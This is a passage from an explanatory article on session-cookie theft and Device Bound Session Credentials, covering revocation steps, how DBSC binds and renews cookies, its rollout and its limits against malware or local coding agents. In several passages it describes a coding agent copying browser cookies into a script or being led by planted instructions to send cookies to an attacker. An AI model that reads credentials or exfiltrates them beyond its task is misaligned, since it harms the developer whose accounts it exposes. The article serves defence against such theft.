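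All this suits a company that already collects logs from its computers. A developer working alone is unlikely to maintain it, and may learn more from the agent's own record of the files it opened and the commands it ran.

### Ending sessions after a suspected exposure

How the developer should respond depends on what the agent obtained. If it only copied Chrome's cookies from a Mac and nobody approved a Keychain request, the cookie values are probably still secret. If it opened Firefox's cookie database, the developer should assume that every session in it is exposed. Blocking the agent's network access may not have kept those sessions private because, as Anthropic notes, the files Claude reads go to the company running the model, even in a sandbox.

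Deleting the cookies from the browser does not help, since the site still accepts the copy. The developer has to end the sessions at each site, in this order:

1. Stop the agent and any program it started, and remove any malware.
2. Delete any saved sign-in files the agent made.
3. Log out of all devices at the email provider and the single sign-on service, which can open other accounts.
4. Do the same at code hosts, cloud providers, banks and the remaining sites. The browser's list of sites with stored data helps to find them.
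5. Change passwords that the browser had saved, if the agent could have read those as well.

Someone who steals a session can use it to create an access token, add an SSH key or set up email forwarding, all of which can keep working after the session ends. The developer should look for these in the account's security settings. JSON Web Tokens may also work until they expire, whatever the developer does.

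If the agent obtained Chrome's key on a Mac or on Linux, the developer has to sign in again and either keep the agent out of the profile folder from then on or replace the key and lose the data Chrome encrypted with it.

Signing in again everywhere, with a second factor at many sites, can take an hour or more and may interrupt automated jobs that used the old sessions. Many people will put it off if they aren't sure anything was stolen. Replacing at least the email, single sign-on, code host and cloud sessions straight away takes a few minutes, and those are the sessions an attacker could do the most damage with.

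## Device-bound sessions: making a copied cookie expire

Software alone cannot reliably prevent malware from copying cookies on any operating system, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), which announced Google's different approach in April. Malware that runs as the user can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, which is how infostealers got past app-bound encryption.

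Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a new web protocol from Google, renews short-lived cookies only if the browser proves it holds a key kept on the device. A thief can still copy the cookie, but the copy stops working within minutes. Google first described the project in 2024 in *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, which pointed out that stolen cookies keep working after the user has removed the malware. Until then, sites had mostly tried to recognise stolen sessions by signs such as a new IP address or device, but persistent attackers could often get around these checks.

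### How a site binds a session

*Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) is the first public draft of the DBSC standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Google engineers edit the standard, and Microsoft helped with the design. DBSC relies on a key pair. The browser signs data with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

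At sign-in, the browser registers a key:

1. The user signs in as usual. The site's reply invites the browser to bind the session and normally includes a challenge, a fresh random value for the browser to sign.
2. The browser creates a key pair for this session only. Chrome keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware.
3. The browser signs the challenge and sends the signature and the public key to the site.
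4. The site stores the public key with its record of the session. It replies with a session identifier, a list of the cookies to protect and a short-lived cookie.

For the next few minutes, the browser sends the cookie with each request and signs nothing. Then it has to renew it:

1. The cookie expires. The browser holds back the next request that needs it and contacts the site's refresh address.
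2. The site sends a new challenge.
3. The browser has the hardware sign the challenge and returns the result.
4. The site checks the signature and sends a new short-lived cookie.
5. The browser releases the request it was holding, now with the new cookie.

In simplified form, the check is:

signature = Sign(private key, challenge)

renew the cookie only if Verify(public key, challenge, signature) succeeds

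A thief can't reuse an old signature because the site uses a new challenge each time. The browser may also renew a cookie shortly before it expires, so the user doesn't have to wait.

Most of the site can keep checking an ordinary cookie, because only the sign-in code and two new addresses deal with keys. Earlier attempts were harder to adopt. One of them, Token Binding, tied cookies to the encrypted connection between browser and site. Delitz (2025) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* that large sites often end that connection at a separate machine in front of the servers that handle sign-ins, and that passing the information on to those servers proved too difficult. According to Garrett's *Preventing token theft*, the Token Binding standard was finished in October 2018, and Chrome dropped its partial support the following month.

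### The TPM and the Secure Enclave

On Windows, Chrome keeps the private key in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that is either a separate chip or built into the processor. Windows 11 requires a TPM. On a Mac, Chrome uses the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of Apple's chips with its own processor. Both can create a key and sign data with it without exposing the private key to the browser or the operating system, so malware that copies the whole disk and all of Chrome's memory still can't sign a challenge on another computer.

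DBSC doesn't require a signature with every request because TPMs are slow. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* reports that in Chrome's measurements, the median signature took 200 milliseconds and one in twenty took 600 milliseconds or more. At the median speed, signing 100 requests for a page one at a time would take 20 seconds. With a ten-minute cookie, the browser needs one signature every ten minutes.

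Cookies can't be too short-lived either. Scott Helme, who runs a public test site for DBSC, writes in *Introducing dbsc.dev* that he set its cookie to last three minutes because anything shorter kept running into limits on TPM signing.

An early 2025 version of the explainer estimated that about 60 percent of Chrome's Windows users had suitable hardware, and that the share was growing. A site can't check whether a particular user has it, because the site receives a public key and a valid signature but no proof of where the private key is stored. The designers left out such proof for privacy, since it could help sites recognise a device. For the same reason, each session has its own key, and the browser deletes the key when the user clears the site's data.

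### A cookie copied at minute three

Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome's guide for web developers, uses a ten-minute cookie as its example. Suppose the user signs in at 12:00, and malware copies the cookie at 12:03 and sends it to a thief.

| Time | The user's browser | The thief's browser |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Receives cookie A | Has nothing |
| 12:03 | Uses cookie A | Receives a copy of A and can use the account |
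| 12:10 | Signs a challenge and receives cookie B | Can't sign the challenge, so loses access |
| 12:20 | Signs another challenge and receives cookie C | Still has no access |

The thief's time is the cookie's lifetime minus its age when copied:

10 minutes − 3 minutes = 7 minutes

The copied cookie works for at most ten minutes, and for five on average if the theft happens at a random moment. The ordinary sign-in cookie in Rubery's guide lasts 30 days, so a copy made three minutes after it was issued would work for almost all of that time.

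The site has to enforce the deadline itself by refusing cookie A after 12:10, because a thief's program can ignore the expiry date.

Refusing cookie A too early causes a different problem. If the browser renews the cookie at 12:09, some requests it has already sent will still contain cookie A. Helme founded Report URI, a web security service that was among the first sites to use DBSC. He writes in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* that Report URI at first treated such requests as theft and logged out real users at random. It now accepts the previous cookie until that cookie would have expired anyway.

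Seven minutes may be long enough for an automated program to do lasting harm, such as downloading email or creating an access token that outlasts the session. Garrett dislikes this window but still considers DBSC a clear improvement on ordinary cookies.

If the malware is still running at 12:10, it can also copy cookie B, and then C. But once the user removes the malware, the last copy expires within ten minutes. The stolen Claude sessions that thieves used in August 2026 had no such deadline, and Anthropic had to end them.

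### Which version of Chrome has it

Different sources give different version numbers for DBSC, mainly because Google turned it on gradually. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* announced it for Chrome 145, whereas Ackerman and colleagues gave version 146 in April 2026. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* quotes Google's release notes for organisations, in which the gradual rollout starts with version 145 on Windows and 147 on macOS. So 145 was the first Windows version with DBSC for some users, and 146 was current when Google announced it to the public.

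In August, TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) gave later Chrome version numbers: 147 for Windows and 150 for macOS. The Windows number is probably a mistake, since Google had already announced the feature for earlier versions. The macOS number may reflect a later stage of the rollout. Helme found that Google had put his Mac in a comparison group whose name refers to a split after version 149.

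Having the right version of Chrome therefore doesn't guarantee protection on a Mac. In the source code Helme examined, DBSC was on by default only on Windows. On a Mac, it depended on settings that Google sends to each browser, and Helme's comparison group had the key service turned off.

### Other browsers and Linux

| Browser | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Available on computers with a TPM |
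| Chrome on macOS | Rolling out gradually |
| Chrome on Linux | None for ordinary use |
| Edge | Included from version 147, probably on Windows and macOS |
| Firefox | None, and Mozilla opposes the proposal |
| Safari | None announced |

Edge is the only browser in the table on which the sources conflict. Microsoft (2026) lists DBSC among the new features of Edge 147, released on 9 April, but Helme later called Chrome the only browser with DBSC. Microsoft's release notes are better evidence, though they don't list the operating systems on which Edge supports it. Delitz, whose company sells sign-in software, infers that these are Windows and macOS because Edge shares code with Chrome.

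No browser supports DBSC on Linux for ordinary use, according to Delitz's table (checked in October 2026), though developers can test it there with keys kept in software. Linux users without a keyring, whose Chrome cookies have the weakest encryption, therefore don't get this protection either.

When Chromium's developers proposed the release in their *Intent to Ship*, neither Mozilla nor Apple's browser team had taken a position. By October, Delitz listed Mozilla's position as negative. One critic had already asked W3C's architecture reviewers to reject the design. In May 2025, Thomson (2025) proposed that the reviewers record themselves as "unsatisfied" and outlined an alternative closer to how cookies already work. Without Mozilla's support, Firefox users have no way to make copied cookies expire quickly, and Firefox also doesn't encrypt cookies by default.

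### Few websites outside Google

Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was on by default in Chrome on Windows for Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations. The change also covers personal Google accounts. Neither administrators nor users can turn DBSC off, though administrators can see in their logs when Google binds a session. Delitz reports that Google's requirements for Workspace still listed only Windows in October, so a Google session on a Mac may be unprotected even if Chrome there supports DBSC.

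Report URI has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) believes it is one of the first sites outside Google to use DBSC with real users. Okta took part in Google's trials, but that doesn't show that Okta now binds its customers' sessions.

Tools for other sites are still at an early stage. *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) reports that version 11 of .NET, Microsoft's widely used programming platform, includes only experimental support for DBSC. So for most accounts in a developer's browser, a copied cookie probably still works for as long as it would have before DBSC.

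### How much theft it has prevented

Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft among protected sessions since Google launched an early version. They don't give a percentage, the number of sessions or the method of counting, and Google doesn't appear to have published these elsewhere.

A large effect is plausible, because if a thief collects cookies to sell later, the protected ones will have expired by then. But users with protected sessions have an up-to-date browser and fairly recent hardware, so they might suffer fewer thefts anyway. Thieves may also have turned to other accounts, in which case total theft would have fallen by less.

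Google may have the data to settle this. Helme's Mac was in a comparison group without DBSC, so Google could compare thefts between groups with and without it. However, Google may have set up these groups to measure speed or reliability.

### When a bound session turns back into an ordinary one

A site that adopts DBSC still has to accept browsers without it. If the browser doesn't register a key, the user gets an ordinary session and sees no error. This makes DBSC safe to introduce, but it also lets failures go unnoticed.

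Helme describes three such failures at Report URI:

- **A lost key.** After sign-in, Chrome registered its key while the account page was still loading. The page then saved an older copy of the session record over the new one, which erased the key. The logs still showed a successful registration.
- **An unreadable record.** The site's code treated a damaged record of the key as if no key existed, and so accepted the cookie alone.
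- **Single sign-on.** When a user arrived from a company's sign-in page, Chrome left the session cookie out of the registration request because the visit had started at another site. The site rejected the request, and Chrome didn't try again.

Report URI has fixed all three, but other sites could easily repeat these mistakes.

Chrome sometimes can't renew the short-lived cookie, for example because the TPM is busy or the site's refresh address doesn't respond. Rubery suggests that sites also keep a long-lived cookie to distinguish these temporary failures from a user who isn't signed in, and require the short-lived one for sensitive operations. If a site accepts the long-lived cookie alone for everything else, a thief who copies it can still use those parts of the account for weeks.

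DBSC protects only cookies. Tokens in site storage work as before, as do the separate tokens that coding agents and other command-line tools use to sign in.

### Malware that is present at sign-in

DBSC assumes that the device is free of malware when the browser registers its key. According to W3C, malware already controlling the browser at that point can bind the session to a key the attacker controls. The attacker could then renew the cookies from another computer for as long as the session lasts.

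Single sign-on makes this easier. Someone already signed in to a company's identity provider can usually open a new session at another site without typing a password. W3C warns that malware with brief access to the computer could open such a session by itself and register its own key at the second site. The attacker would then control the new session, even though the session at the identity provider remained properly bound.

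The advice to remove an infostealer before signing in again therefore applies to sites with DBSC too.

### What a local agent can still do

DBSC's main threat model, in W3C's explainer, is an attacker who can read and change the browser's memory and files, possibly with administrator rights. DBSC is also meant to limit the damage if someone intercepts web traffic or a server accidentally logs cookies. In each case, it should keep temporary access from becoming long-term access.

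Device-bound sessions aren't meant to stop an attacker who is still on the device. W3C expects that any program running as the user can probably get the hardware to sign a challenge, even though it can't copy the key. Such a program can also keep copying new cookies from the browser.

For coding agents, DBSC mainly limits the harm from cookies that leave the computer. If planted instructions persuade an agent to send a bound cookie to an attacker, the attacker has minutes to use it. If the agent accidentally leaves a bound cookie in a conversation log or publishes it with the project's code, the cookie will almost certainly have expired before anyone finds it.

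DBSC also helps a little against an agent that can only read files. The browser renews a device-bound cookie when the user visits the site, or in advance while one of the site's pages is open. If an agent searches the profile an hour after the user closed the last page, it should find only an expired cookie, unless the site also keeps a long-lived one. An ordinary session cookie might work for another month.

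If the company dashboard in the earlier example used DBSC and the agent managed to copy its cookie into the download script, the download would work for a few minutes and then fail, which might prompt the developer to ask how the script had signed in. But because the agent can run commands, it could copy a new cookie before each download, as long as the browser kept renewing it.

An agent connected to the developer's open browser avoids this problem, because Chrome signs each challenge in the background whether a person or an agent is using the page.

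W3C hopes that malware will be easier to detect if it has to act on the victim's computer. This reasoning makes sense for an infostealer, which would otherwise only need to copy the cookies. It is less convincing for a coding agent, because the developer expects the agent to run programs and perhaps to use the browser. Keeping the agent away from the browser profile and the open browser is still necessary, even for sites that use DBSC.

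The saved sign-in files that testing tools create should also become less dangerous. A new browser that loads such a file gets the cookie but not the key, so it can't renew the session. This also inconveniences developers, who may have to test with an account that doesn't use DBSC.

### Planned extensions

One extension would close the gap in single sign-on by having the second site require the same key that the browser registered with the identity provider, so malware that arrived later couldn't substitute its own. W3C's 2025 draft describes how this could work. Both sites would have to agree to share the key, because a shared key could otherwise help them track the user. In an August review of the working group's plans, Cáceres (2026) mentions DBSC for single sign-on as one of the group's projects and suggests coordinating with W3C's group on federated identity.

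Another extension, DBSC(E), is for organisations. It links each session's key to a device key that the organisation has already registered, so malware present at sign-in can't bind the session to a key of its own. The device still has to be free of malware when the organisation registers it, but that can happen before the employee starts using the computer. Ackerman and colleagues also want to let sites bind sessions using existing certificates or hardware security keys.

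Google is also considering software keys for devices without suitable hardware. These could bring DBSC to more Linux computers, but they would be easier to steal. If the browser saved such a key in its profile folder, an agent that could read the folder could copy both the key and the cookies and renew the session elsewhere. Helme decided against software keys for Report URI because he sees the hardware as the whole value of DBSC. Software keys could still protect against someone who obtains only the cookies, such as from a server's logs, provided that sites don't treat these keys as equal to keys in a TPM.
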